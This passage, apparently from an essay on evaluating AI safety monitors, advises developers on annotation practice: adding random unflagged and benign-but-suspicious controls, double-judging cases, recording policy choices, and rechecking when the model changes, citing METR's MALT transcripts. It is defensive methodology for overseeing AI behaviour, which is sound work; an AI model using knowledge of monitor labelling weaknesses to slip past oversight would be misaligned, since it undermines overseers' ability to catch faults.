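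Before applying the medical evidence, a developer should check whether annotators judged only flagged cases and, if so, add a random sample of unflagged cases. METR's *MALT* (2025), a set of manually reviewed transcripts for testing monitors, includes many confirmed benign runs as controls. Controls are also useful for training, provided they include harmless behaviour that looks suspicious.

Annotators should also judge some cases twice, which neither the psychiatrists nor the HealthBench physicians did. Adjudicators should see arguments for both sides or for neither, and the monitor should have access to the evidence behind their rulings. When a dispute is about policy, the developer should record who chose the policy, so that nobody mistakes a later policy change for a change in the AI system's behaviour.

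These checks have to continue when the AI system changes. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists disagreed much more about boundaries in GPT-5's responses (0.92 points) than in those of any other model in the study. A new system can therefore change which cases annotators dispute, even if the annotators and their instructions stay the same.
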